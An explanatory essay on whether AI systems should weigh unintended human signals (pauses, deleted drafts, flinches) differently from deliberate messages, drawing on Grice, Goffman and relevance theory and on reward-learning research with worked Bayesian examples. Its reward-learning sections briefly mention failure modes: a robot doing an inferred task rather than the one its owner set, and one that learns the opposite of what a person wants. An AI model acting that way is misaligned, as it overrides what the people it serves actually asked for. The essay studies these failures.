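# Should AI treat unintended human signals differently from deliberate communication?

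## What separates telling people something from giving it away?

People type requests, answer questions and press thumbs-up buttons to communicate something to AI systems. They also pause, delete, scroll past, raise their voices and keep odd hours, and software that records such behaviour can often infer things about them that they were not trying to communicate. Much research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, treats all of this as evidence about the person's hidden preferences. But philosophers of language have long held that telling someone something is a special kind of act, and writers on testimony, authority and privacy give reasons to think that a deliberate message has a distinct status. Which view an AI system should follow is an open question, and the answer affects how assistants, recommender systems and household robots should behave.

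A signal, in this discussion, is anything observable about a person that carries information about them, whether or not they meant it to. (Biologists use the word more narrowly, for features that evolved because of their effect on receivers, and call a feature that merely happens to be informative a cue.)

Suppose a user opens an AI writing assistant at three in the morning for help with a letter. The user types a message, deletes it, types another version, pauses, deletes that too, and then sends "I'm fine, just fix the letter." The software has recorded the hour, the deleted drafts and the length of each pause. In the message, the user asks for help and claims to be fine. The rest of the record suggests that the user may not be fine, although a night-shift worker who types badly would leave much the same traces. The linguist Tim Wharton gives a similar spoken example in *Pragmatics and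 Non-Verbal Communication*. Jack, yawning and very pale, with dark patches under his eyes, says that he feels a little tired but is OK, honestly. His listeners conclude that he is much less well than he would like them to believe.

### Grice's analysis

The usual starting point for separating what Jack says from what his face gives away is *Meaning*, a short paper by the British philosopher Paul Grice (1957). It distinguishes two uses of the verb "to mean". Spots mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. If the spots meant measles, then the patient had measles. But the three rings can mean that the bus is full even when it is half empty, because the conductor has made a mistake. The conductor also meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the rings nonnatural.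 What a particular person means by a particular utterance or gesture is now usually called speaker meaning.

A reliable association between an action and a fact is not enough for speaker meaning. Grice pointed out that people tend to put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance. Anyone who sees them do it may draw the right conclusion, but putting on the coat does not tell anybody about the dance. Much of what a recommender system learns about its users comes from similar behavior, which supports a conclusion but isn't meant to communicate it.

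Grice argued that someone means something by an act only if they intend it to produce a belief in an audience and also intend the audience to recognise that intention. He added the second condition because the first can be met without telling anyone anything. For example, a man might leave another man's handkerchief near a murder scene so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends to produce a belief, but he has told the detective nothing, because he does not intend the detective to recognise what he is trying to do.

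Grice thought that even "deliberately and openly letting someone know" something falls short of telling them. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a platter, he wants her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt he also wants her to recognise that he wants this. Grice nevertheless denied that Herod meant, in the nonnatural sense, that John was dead. He took the same view of a child who feels faint and lets its mother see how pale it is, and of a father who leaves the china his daughter has broken lying around for his wife to see.

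Grice explained the difference by comparing a photograph with a drawing. Suppose you show Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being over-familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would become suspicious even if you had left the photograph in his room by accident, so his suspicion doesn't depend on your wish to inform him. Now suppose you draw the scene and show him the drawing. Whether Mr X believes anything depends on whether he thinks you are informing him, since you might only be doodling or trying to make art. Grice thought you meant something only in the case of the drawing.

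The finished analysis has three intentions, each built on the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates them with a driver who flashes her headlights at you at night. She intends:

1. that you believe your own lights are off;
2. that you recognise that she intends you to believe this;
3. that your recognising it be part of your reason for believing it.

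Grice's last intention is meant to exclude the cases of Herod and the photograph. Salome can see for herself that John is dead, and Herod's wish that she believe it adds nothing to the evidence. But when another driver flashes her headlights at you, the flash is no evidence about your own lights until you ask why she is doing it. Once you see that she is trying to tell you something, and assume that she is honest and can see your lights, you have a reason to check the switch. Grice's last requirement therefore picks out the cases in which the audience relies on the person as well as on what is in front of them.

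Grice required that recognising a speaker's intention give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause the response. He imagined a man who involuntarily blushes whenever he recognises a certain grunt and the intention behind it. Grice thought the grunt does not mean anything, because the man cannot control his blush and so can have no reason for producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this requirement with Grice's picture of people as beings who freely set their own ends, in conversation as in other activities.

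The same distinction applies to attempts to direct people. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving, but only the wave depends on the driver understanding what the policeman wants. Similarly, a user who shuts a laptop halfway through an answer ends it without anyone having to understand anything, while a user who types "stop" relies on the system to interpret the word as a request.

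Of all Grice's examples, the frown comes closest to the signals that AI systems collect. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, and a deliberate frown made to convey displeasure leads an onlooker to the same belief. Grice argued that the two still differ in meaning, because the onlooker reaches the belief about the deliberate frown by recognising the intention behind it. An onlooker who sees that a frown is deliberate but thinks it has some other purpose, such as an actor's rehearsal, has little or no reason to think the frowner displeased. Two signals can therefore look alike and support the same conclusion for different reasons. A spontaneous frown is informative because displeasure tends to produce it, while a deliberate one is informative because the frowner can expect others to see what it is for.

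The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* retells Dennis Stampe's case of a bridge game, which exposes a gap in Grice's analysis. An employee is playing against his boss and wants the boss to win. The boss would welcome the sentiment but would dislike anything as crude as a signal. So when the employee picks up a good hand, he smiles in a way that is almost like a spontaneous smile of pleasure. He intends the boss to notice that the smile is fake, to work out that the employee wanted it to pass for genuine, and to infer that the hand is good. All three of Grice's intentions are present, yet the employee has not told the boss anything, because he is hiding part of what he is doing. Grice preferred to repair the analysis by excluding hidden intentions. Stephen Schiffer proposed instead that speaker and hearer must have mutual knowledge of the relevant intentions,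 meaning that each knows about them, knows that the other knows, and so on. The dispute over the repair is technical and unsettled, but both sides agree that a person who tells somebody something does it openly.

### Four questions about an unintended signal

From here on, a message is something a person does to inform or direct someone, intending them to recognise that purpose. A leak is a signal that the person did not intend as a message. This definition of a message is slightly wider than Grice's speaker meaning because it includes the cases of Herod and the pale child, for reasons explained below.

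People call a signal "unintended" for several reasons, and four questions help distinguish them. Did the person control it? Did they mean it to inform anyone? Did they mean it for this audience? Did they mean it for this use?

| Signal | Control? | To inform? | This audience? | This use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blush | No | No | No | No |
| Walking round a carpet in muddy boots | Yes | No | No | No |
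| A remark that a stranger overhears | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A thumbs-up that a company later trains a model on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the user knew |
| A pale face deliberately left on view | The showing, not the pallor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The blush and the walk round the carpet are examples of the two kinds of leak. A blush is an involuntary response, which the person may wish had not happened. The walk is a revealing action, a voluntary act that someone does for a purpose other than communicating and that happens to be informative. The walker wants a clean carpet and is not addressing anyone. An observer learns something from both, but only the walk reflects a choice, which took the walker a few extra steps.

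In the 3 a.m. case, the pauses may be involuntary responses, and working at that hour is a revealing action. The deleted drafts are harder to classify. The user began each one as a message, then decided not to send it. The user deleted them voluntarily, to get the wording right or to keep something back, so they count as leaks. They are unusual leaks, though, because their content may be exactly what the user chose not to say.

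Whether a signal is a message depends on the audience. Suppose someone tells a friend in a café that she is looking for another job, and her manager overhears from the next table. She has told her friend but given it away to her manager. A voice assistant that picks up a conversation between two people in a kitchen is in the manager's position.

The difficulty with the thumbs-up is how the company uses it. A user who presses the button plainly means to tell the company that an answer helped. Whether the user also means to change how a model answers other people depends largely on what the company had explained. Grice's analysis does not help here, because he held that only a speaker's primary intention belongs to what the speaker means. If I give a man information in the hope that he will act on it, the action I hope for is not part of what my words mean. So a person can be fully understood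 and still object to what the hearer does next, and the objection will have to rest on something other than a theory of meaning, such as permission or privacy.

The last row is Grice's faint child again. The child cannot turn pale at will, but it can turn towards its mother or hide under a blanket. Wharton had pointed to such cases in *Natural Pragmatics and Natural Codes*, arguing that Grice's two-way division overlooks that people may intentionally show signs that occur spontaneously. Someone can therefore control a signal without meaning to inform anyone, as the walker does, or communicate with a signal they don't control, as the child does with its pallor.

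### Given and given off

The sociologist Erving Goffman drew a distinction close to Grice's in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, between the expressions people give and those they give off. People give expressions by using words, or substitutes for words, openly and solely to convey their commonly understood meaning. They give off expressions through a much wider range of actions, which others treat as revealing something about them, on the assumption that they acted for some reason other than to convey that information.

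In the Shetland crofting community where Goffman did fieldwork, one crofter's wife would serve local dishes to a visitor from the mainland and listen with a polite smile as he claimed to like them, while noting how fast he lifted his fork and how eagerly he chewed. To find out what one acquaintance really thought of another, she would watch the first one's face while the second was busy talking to somebody else. She used the behaviour that people seemed least able to control to check the behaviour they controlled easily. Goffman saw a basic asymmetry in this, because the person observed is presumably aware of only one stream of communication, while the observer has two. The asymmetry is greater in the 3 a.m. case, where the user may not know that anything reaches the assistant before they press send.

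Goffman warned, though, that his distinction has "only initial validity", since people can deceive with what they give and feign what they give off. Islanders sitting in dark cottages enjoyed watching a neighbour approach and put on a sociable face just before the door. Some neighbours realised this and put the face on a long way from the house. A feigned expression like this is a counterfeit leak. The person intends it to inform others but also intends them not to notice that intention, so it is neither a message nor a true leak. Stampe's bridge player does something similar but more devious. Goffman described the result as an information game, a cycle of concealment and discovery that could go on forever. He thought observers would usually keep the upper hand, because people are better at seeing through calculated spontaneity than at producing it.

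### Showing, telling and half-meaning

Dan Sperber and Wilson (2015), the founders of relevance theory, raise a different objection to Grice in *Beyond Speaker's Meaning*. Relevance theory explains how audiences work out what a communicator intends, guided by the expectation that the communicator has offered something worth their attention. Sperber and Wilson see no sharp break between telling and showing. Suppose someone invited to play squash replies by displaying a bandaged leg. The friend who invited them can see the bandage but has to infer that they can't play, since the bandage may be fake or may cover a scratch. The friend infers this partly by asking why the leg is being displayed now. If the leg were in a plaster cast, the friend would hardly need to rely on the person's intentions. Now suppose the question is whether the leg is bandaged, and the person answers by slowly raising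 a long skirt. At first the friend sees only what might be the edge of a bandage and has to take the rest on trust, but needs less trust as more of the leg shows.

Grice might answer that a case counts as meaning wherever recognising the intention contributes anything. Sperber and Wilson reply that most cases of showing would then count as meaning, and the ordinary difference between the two would be lost. They prefer to drop Grice's last requirement and study the whole range together as ostensive communication. This involves an informative intention, to make something evident to an audience, and a communicative intention, to make it evident to both parties that one has the informative intention. Ostensive communication seems the better basis for thinking about AI systems. A user who uploads a photograph of a rash in answer to a chatbot's question is addressing the chatbot just as much as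 a user who describes the rash in words, so it would be odd to class the photograph with involuntary signals such as blushes.

Both ends of this continuum are deliberate and open. Someone who is asked the time can point at a clock, at one end, or say "five o'clock", at the other, and either way they want the questioner to see that they are answering. A leak is not on the continuum because nobody is answering anything.

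A single utterance can nevertheless carry both messages and leaks. In another of Sperber and Wilson's examples, Robert suggests a walk and Susan says that the weather is really awful. Robert gathers that she does not want to go, as she intended. He may also gather from her voice that she has a sore throat, which she did not mean to tell him. He tells the two apart by considering which conclusions would make her remark relevant to his suggestion in a way she could have expected. Wilson and Wharton, in *Relevance and prosody*, likewise observe that stress and intonation contribute both to overt communication and to more covert or accidental transmission of information. Whether a person meant to convey something therefore has to be judged separately for each piece of information, rather than by channel, with text on one side and tone of voice on the other.

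This applies to typing too. In *A Deflationary Account of Metaphor*, Sperber and Wilson count the traces of actions, such as writings, as ostensive stimuli if the person manifestly intends them to attract an addressee's attention and convey some content. The sentence the user sent at 3 a.m. and the drafts the user deleted are all traces of typing, but only the sentence meets the condition about intention.

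A more troubling objection is that much ordinary expression is half-intended. People let out sighs they could have stifled, or hear their voices becoming sharp and don't soften them. Wharton notes that speakers may be aware of their gestures and tones of voice without being able to control them. Goffman lists people who calculate the impression they make without quite knowing it, and others who express themselves in a certain way mainly because their group or position requires it. The user who wrote "I'm fine" may have half hoped that the curtness would prompt a question, in which case there may be no fact about whether it was a message.

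Laughter is also hard to classify. Bonard (2023), in *Underdeterminacy without ostension*, notes that most laughter is spontaneous, yet it evolved to transmit information, so its function is to inform others even when the laugher doesn't intend to. It doesn't fit Grice's natural meaning either, because people can fake a laugh, whereas spots that mean measles cannot occur without measles. *Communicative signs meaning naturally* (2010) argues more generally that Grice's two categories cannot cover every case. Many writers now loosen the definition of natural meaning to include signs that only make something probable, and pauses and deletions at 3 a.m. will fit only that looser definition.

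Bonard also shows that a leak may require a lot of interpretation. According to his review of the acoustic studies, soft, low, brief laughter can accompany any of eleven states, including amusement, fear, contempt and an urge to be aggressive. Listeners usually know which state a laugh expresses and what that state is about. They interpret a remark by assuming that the speaker chose the words to suit the conversation and reasoning backwards from that choice, but they can't interpret a spontaneous laugh this way because the person didn't choose it.

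These objections show that not every signal falls neatly into one class or the other. The clear cases still differ, and the practical difference is in what people can later deny. Someone who sighs can say they were only breathing out, and someone who types slowly can say they were tired. The user who sent "I'm fine, just fix the letter" cannot deny having said it, and if it was untrue, the user, not the assistant, is responsible. The bridge player chose a smile over a word because he could deny what the smile meant. Half-intended expression is attractive for the same reason, since it lets people be noticed without having spoken. An AI system that treats a sigh as a statement takes away the person's chance to deny meaning anything by it.

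### How AI systems learn from people

AI systems take in both messages and leaks, while serving a person and while developers are training the model. Instructions work mainly while the system is serving someone. A language model responds to the words the user submits and whatever else the product's designers supply. An ordinary chat assistant never receives deleted drafts, but the assistant in the 3 a.m. case does because somebody built the software to record keystrokes and pass them on. Developers also train on instructions by collecting requests with good answers and adjusting the model until it produces similar answers.

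Ratings matter mostly in training. A user presses a thumbs-up button, or a paid rater reads two answers and picks the better one. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with that model. The rater meant only to compare two answers, but the second model applies that judgment to a vast number of answers nobody has rated.

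Behaviour logs record what people do while using a product, such as clicks, viewing time, purchases, rephrased questions and abandoned sessions. A recommender system uses such a log to predict what a person will click on or watch next, and ranks its suggestions accordingly. The developers of an assistant can similarly count a copied answer as a success and a repeated question as a failure. Logs contain mostly revealing action, and cameras, microphones and wearable sensors add involuntary responses. Log data is far more plentiful than ratings because people produce it without stopping to judge anything. The record of the 3 a.m. session could become training material, with each deleted draft used as an example of worse wording and the sentence the user finally sent as an example of better wording.

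## How does an AI system turn behaviour into evidence of what people want?

A system that learns from a log of someone's behaviour has to infer what the person wanted from what they did, because the log doesn't include their reasons. Researchers call this reward learning. The system tries to learn a reward function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome or course of action is for the person it serves. Early methods learned reward functions from demonstrations, in which a person shows a robot how to do a task. Later methods learned from comparisons, spoken instructions, shoves, presses of an off switch and the condition of a room.

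Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single method for all of these. They observed that "there is much information out there, some purposefully communicated, other leaked", and wanted robots to learn from both. Their method is the strongest argument for treating messages and leaks alike, because a system can use it to interpret behaviour without first deciding whether the person meant to communicate. The system needs to know only what else the person could have done.

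### Behaviour as a choice

Jeon and colleagues treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options. Sometimes the options are explicit, as when a rater sees two answers and picks one. More often they are implicit. Someone who switches off a robot could have done nothing, and someone who says "avoid the rug" could have said "hurry up". Nobody shows the system these implicit options, so its designers have to guess them.

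A reward function scores what a robot does, so it does not score a person's sentence or button press. The method therefore also needs a grounding function, which links each of the person's options to the robot behaviour it stands for. For example, doing nothing about a moving robot stands for the rest of its planned path.

The method then assumes that people tend to choose the options that lead to better behaviour, but sometimes make mistakes. If r is the reward function and ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that option c stands for, the probability that a person chooses c is

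P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options c′. This is the Boltzmann formula, which psychologists and economists also use to model choices. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is very large the person almost always chooses the best. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by supposing that we know only how far, on average, someone's choices fall short of the best available. Of all the probability distributions that fit this fact, the Boltzmann formula adds the fewest further assumptions.

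The formula gives the probability of the behaviour if we know what the person wants. Bayes' rule turns this round:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

The system starts with a probability, P(r), for each candidate reward function r. It multiplies each probability by the probability that someone with that reward function would have done what this person did, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

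### From instructions to carpets

Jeon and colleagues apply the method to a wide range of behaviour, including these five cases.

| What the person does | Options the system assumes | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Says "avoid the rug" | Every instruction the person might have given | Any path that stays off the rug |
| Pushes the robot aside | Every push the person might have made | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
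| Switches the robot off | Switching off or doing nothing | The path so far, then standing still |
| Leaves a carpet untrodden | Every state the room might have been in | Any past behaviour that would have left the room like this |
| Writes a reward function for the robot | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does in training when it follows that function |

What a system can infer from a person's choice depends heavily on the options they did not choose. A robot told "do not go into the water" could comply by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stand still. The system can work this out by considering the other instructions the person could have given, which linguists call pragmatic inference. A push moves the robot at one instant, but the system can treat it as a choice of a whole altered path and learn a preference that applies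 on other occasions. Switching the robot off, which researchers first analysed in a model called the off-switch game, likewise shows that the person preferred a stationary robot to the path it was about to take.

A robot can infer what people want from the effects of their past actions. If people could have reached a door either across a carpet or along a paved path, and the carpet is pristine, they have probably been going round it on purpose, even though the robot never saw them do so. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced this idea with the example of a vase. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. The vase is still intact after Alice has been moving about the room for some time, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

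Their algorithm works through the histories that could have led to the room's present state and infers which preferences would have made those histories likely. In small simulated worlds, a robot using it avoided the vase. In another test, a robot with no stated goal began to harvest apples after finding two in a basket. The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would not have broken it whatever her preferences, so the intact vase gave no evidence of them, and the robot walked through it. The inference also depended on how long the algorithm assumed Alice had been there. If she had picked only two apples in a hundred time steps, she could not have wanted apples very much.

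*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the approach to harder problems by simulating backwards from the observed state, but concluded that such information cannot completely replace more direct supervision. Shah and colleagues were also unsure whether robots should take on tasks they infer this way, since a robot might perform an inferred task instead of the one Alice set.

The reward function that a designer writes for a robot is at the other extreme from the carpet, since it is about as deliberate and explicit as a message can be. Yet *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argued that even this is only an observation about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer expects her robot to encounter grass and dirt, and writes a reward function that favours dirt paths. The robot then comes across lava, which she had not considered.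 If it takes the reward function literally, it may drive into the lava.

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the settings they have in mind. In a world without lava, a function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one the engineer wrote, so the robot should treat both as equally likely to be what the engineer wanted. In the simulations, the robot planned for the worst case among the plausible reward functions, and it entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written function literally. But a robot that avoids everything its designer did not foresee will also avoid unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold.

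### A worked example

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug, and its owner switches it off. The robot's software starts with a probability of one half that the rug matters to the owner. Crossing the rug is worth −2 if it matters and +1 if it doesn't. Stopping is worth 0 either way, and β is 1.

- If the rug matters, the owner switches the robot off with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.
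- If the rug does not matter, the owner switches it off with probability 1 / (1 + e¹), or about 0.27.
- The probability that the rug matters therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77.

The answer depends heavily on β. With β at 5, which represents a much more reliable owner, the same press would raise the probability to 0.99. With β at 0.2, the probability would rise only to 0.57.

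Now suppose that a camera also saw the owner flinch as the robot approached the rug. Imagine that, from earlier observations, the software's designers know that this owner flinches 70% of the time when something that matters is at risk, and 30% of the time when nothing is. To combine signals, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities:

P(c₁, c₂ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × P(c₂ | r)

The products are 0.88 × 0.7 = 0.616 if the rug matters and 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.081 if it does not. Dividing the first by their sum raises the probability that the rug matters from 0.7 to about 0.88.

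This calculation does not use the fact that the owner meant to press the switch and did not mean to flinch. The flinch is somewhat weaker evidence than the switch, for which the corresponding rates are 88% and 27%, but the difference is one of degree. An involuntary response more reliable than the switch would count for more. If the system's job is to do what the owner wants, it seems perverse to discard the flinch because the owner did not intend it. Extra evidence will not make a system's decisions worse on average, provided that the system weighs its evidence correctly and that gathering more uses no resources and has no side effects.

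Messages also leave a lot out. Alice forgot the vase, the engineer forgot the lava, and few people could list everything they don't want a household robot to do. Leaks can fill some of these gaps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) formalises this argument. If two sources of data leave different things uncertain about the reward function, combining them leaves less uncertainty than either alone. The benefit may be limited in practice, because most of the sources it examines leave similar things uncertain.

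This approach also allows reliability to be measured. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that a demonstration may be much harder to give than an answer to a comparison, so each kind of feedback should have its own value of β, the measure of reliability. They estimated β from feedback that people gave in pursuit of a known goal. In both simulations and a user study, the fitted values led to better inferences than a default value. Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low, because the system then drew confident conclusions from people's mistakes. A low estimate of reliability is therefore safer for an unfamiliar leak. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for each comparison, giving less weight to those that a cognitive bias has probably distorted.

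How much a signal reveals also depends on which options the person can choose between. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the reward function more than demonstrations or corrections can. People can compare any two paths, but a demonstration shows only that one path is at least as good as others from the same starting point. All three kinds of signal are deliberate, so intention does not explain the difference.

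### The choice of how to respond

When a person can respond in several ways, their choice of response is evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues call this meta-choice. Suppose the owner could also have steered the robot round the rug, and that this would have been worth +1 whether or not the rug matters. If we add steering to the list of options, pressing the switch raises the probability that the rug matters to only 0.63, instead of 0.77. An owner worried about the rug would more likely have steered, because that would have protected the rug and still got the robot to its destination.

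Jeon and colleagues model this in two stages, with one β for how well people choose a kind of feedback and another for how well they carry it out. In their simulation, a person watching a robot near lava could either correct its path or switch it off. When every available correction led through lava, the person tended to switch the robot off, and a system that considered the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad. When the person used a good correction, the system learned that reaching the goal was important, because the person could have switched the robot off but didn't. But if the simulated person picked a kind of feedback at random, a system that treated the choice as evidence did worse than one that ignored it.

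In a footnote, Jeon and colleagues limit meta-choice to behaviour that people use to communicate with the robot on purpose, and exclude sources such as the state of a room. The restriction makes sense because an owner who knows that a robot responds to speech, pushes and an off switch can choose among them, but people don't ordinarily keep a carpet clean as an alternative to giving an instruction. It also means that the method still depends partly on distinguishing deliberate communication from unintended signals. The correct interpretation of the owner's silence, or use of the switch, depends on which ways of communicating with the robot the owner had in mind.

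### Responses that nobody chose

A flinch is harder to fit into the method than keeping off a carpet. People who keep off a carpet have chosen where to walk, but a startled person does not weigh flinching against not flinching. There is no set of options, so the Boltzmann formula does not apply. In the worked example, the probabilities for the flinch came from observations of the owner, and only those for the switch came from the formula. Bayes' rule can combine the two, but it does not explain why people flinch. Jeon and colleagues accept that their method will not cover every type of feedback.

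An involuntary response needs a causal model instead, which describes what produces the response and how often. An approaching robot might make the owner flinch, but so might a slammed door or a hot cup of tea. If a door slams as the robot approaches, nearly everyone will flinch, whatever they think of the rug. The 70% and 30% both rise towards 100%, so the flinch is no longer evidence of what the owner thinks of the rug. A system that reads brain responses also needs to account for what else could have caused them.

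Interpreting revealing actions sometimes requires a causal model too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies users who copy a chatbot's answers. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a friendly reply, however much they like it. The paper's model therefore separates liking an answer from being disposed to act on it, and assumes that a user copies an answer only when both are present.

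Suppose a user likes 70% of answers and never copies one they dislike. They copy 80% of the factual answers they like, but only 5% of the conversational replies they like. The chance that they liked an answer they didn't copy is then about 32% for a factual answer and about 69% for a conversational reply. A developer who counted every uncopied answer as a failure would train the model as if nearly all its conversational replies were bad.

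Wang and colleagues prove that their method gives unbiased estimates if it assigns the right probabilities to the possible explanations. They tested it on copying simulated from existing ratings, so the tests could not show how well it separates liking from acting in real users. The model also leaves out people who copy an answer because it is bad, for instance to show a friend.

### Counting one cause twice

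The product rule in the worked example is correct only if the signals are independent once we know whether the rug matters. The switch press and the flinch may well not be. If an owner always flinches when pressing the switch, because reaching for it in a hurry is startling, the flinch adds no evidence beyond the press, and the probability should stay at 0.77. Multiplying as if the two were independent counts the same evidence twice and gives 0.88.

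Adding sensors can make the error worse. If a camera, a microphone and a wristband all record the same flinch, and the software treats the recordings as three independent signals with the same error rates, the probability rises to about 0.98. The correct method is to multiply the probability of the press by the probability of the flinch given both the press and the owner's preference. Designers can estimate the second probability only from records in which the two signals occur together and the owner's preference is known.

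An AI system could make the same mistake with the record of the 3 a.m. session by counting the late hour, the long pauses and the deleted drafts as three separate signs of distress, when a tiring night shift could explain them all. Messages can overlap too, since someone who says "stop" twice has not given two independent reports. But leaks are especially prone to double counting, because a single state such as tiredness can affect face, voice, typing and heart rate at the same time.

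### Wrong assumptions about the person

Even for genuine choices, the method can go badly wrong if the system misjudges which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the robot asked, she could correct the error in a sentence.

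Another simulated person considered only paths that ended at a goal, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed that this person had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so it drew very inaccurate conclusions about the person's preferences and performed poorly. In randomised tests, mistakes about which options the person had considered usually made no difference to what the robot did. But in the worst case, the person's choice was the worst of the options the robot assumed they had considered, and the robot learned the opposite of what they wanted.

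Multiplying the probabilities from different sources doesn't protect a system against such errors. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that relies on her words may assign a high probability to her preferring toast, while one that relies on her behaviour assigns a high probability to her preferring cake. Every candidate reward function then gets a very low probability from at least one method, so the product is tiny for all of them and may be meaningless once rescaled. The paper recommends that the system become less certain when its sources conflict, keep considering a range of intermediate preferences, and ask Alice where it can.

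Recent experiments on combining different kinds of feedback have had mixed results, even when all the feedback was deliberate. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds, including ratings, corrections and descriptions, and trained a separate reward model on each. Combining all six models worked as well as the best single kind of feedback in one simulated environment, but no better than the average kind in another. Since a program generated all the feedback from a known reward function, these tests avoided most of the difficulties that real people would introduce.

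Two papers examine choices that do not reflect a fixed reward function in the way the Boltzmann formula assumes. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who look more carefully at some comparisons than at others. If a single reward function explains their choices, the reward differences those choices imply between A and B, B and C, and C and A must add up to zero. Uneven attention can prevent this, and then no single reward function fits. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes that a true reward function exists but that the person is still discovering it, so early choices may follow a mistaken estimate. It notes that the Boltzmann formula does not by itself describe learning. A user's early clicks may be attempts to find out what is on offer rather than mistakes in pursuing a preference the user already knows.

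*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot learn both how rational people are and what they prefer from their behaviour alone, without making normative assumptions. Alice may eat cake because she prefers it, or because she wants to eat toast but keeps giving in to temptation. A longer record of her meals would not settle the question, because both explanations predict the same meals. The system's designers must assume which of her choices count as mistakes.

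## Does it matter to the inference that a person meant to inform?

The rug calculation used only how often the owner would flinch or press the switch if the rug mattered and how often if it didn't. But those frequencies depend partly on what the person is trying to do. People who want to inform someone behave differently from people who are just doing a task, and an observer who ignores this will misjudge the evidence. So even if an AI system should treat everything a person does as evidence, it needs to account for whether the person meant to communicate.

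### Grass and pavement

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot that watches a person's route to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. The robot already knows that walking on the pavement is allowed. One route crosses the grass, another stays on the pavement, and both are equally good ways to reach the destination. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that grass is forbidden and then sees the person take the pavement.

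If the person is merely walking somewhere, this is weak evidence. Someone who knows that grass is forbidden always takes the pavement, but someone who knows that it is allowed takes the pavement half the time anyway. By Bayes' rule, the probability that grass is forbidden rises to

1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3

If the person is trying to teach the robot the rule, the same walk is conclusive. A teacher who knew that grass was allowed would have walked on it, because the other route could not have shown the robot that it was allowed. A teacher therefore never takes the pavement when grass is allowed, and the probability rises to

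1 / (1 + 0) = 1

The robot has seen the same steps in both cases. If the person had walked across the grass, the robot could have concluded that grass is allowed, whoever the person was. The two interpretations differ only over the walk on the pavement, where the robot is drawing a conclusion from the person not crossing the grass.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, describe a teacher's choices with a general formula. If h is the hypothesis that the teacher wants to get across, the probability that the teacher shows the learner d is

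T(d | h) = L(h | d)^α / Σ L(h | d′)^α

where L(h | d) is the probability that a learner would give to h after seeing d, and the sum runs over everything the teacher could have shown. The number α measures how consistently the teacher picks the most helpful option. At α = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and when α is very large the teacher always picks the best. The Boltzmann formula scores a person's options by the results they lead to, whereas this formula scores them by what they would lead a learner to believe.

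A good example must fit the right hypothesis and also rule out the wrong ones. Ho and colleagues point out that a random draw of even numbers is equally likely to produce "2, 2, 2" and "2, 18, 202". But a learner who saw only the first list would probably conclude that "even numbers" means the number 2.

The formula also covers imperfect teachers. In the pavement example, a learner who thinks the person is just walking will put the probability that grass is allowed at 1 after a walk on the grass and 1/3 after a walk on the pavement. With α = 1, a teacher who knows that grass is allowed will walk on it three times out of four, so an observer who sees a teacher take the pavement should put the probability that grass is forbidden at 4/5. With α = 2, that probability rises to about 0.91.

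Linguists explain much of ordinary conversation in a similar way, using rational speech act models. In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) present these models as a way to turn informal accounts of how people reason in conversation into exact predictions. The standard version, reviewed in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020), starts with an imaginary listener who takes every sentence literally. The speaker chooses words with this listener in mind, and the real listener interprets them by asking why such a speaker would have chosen them.

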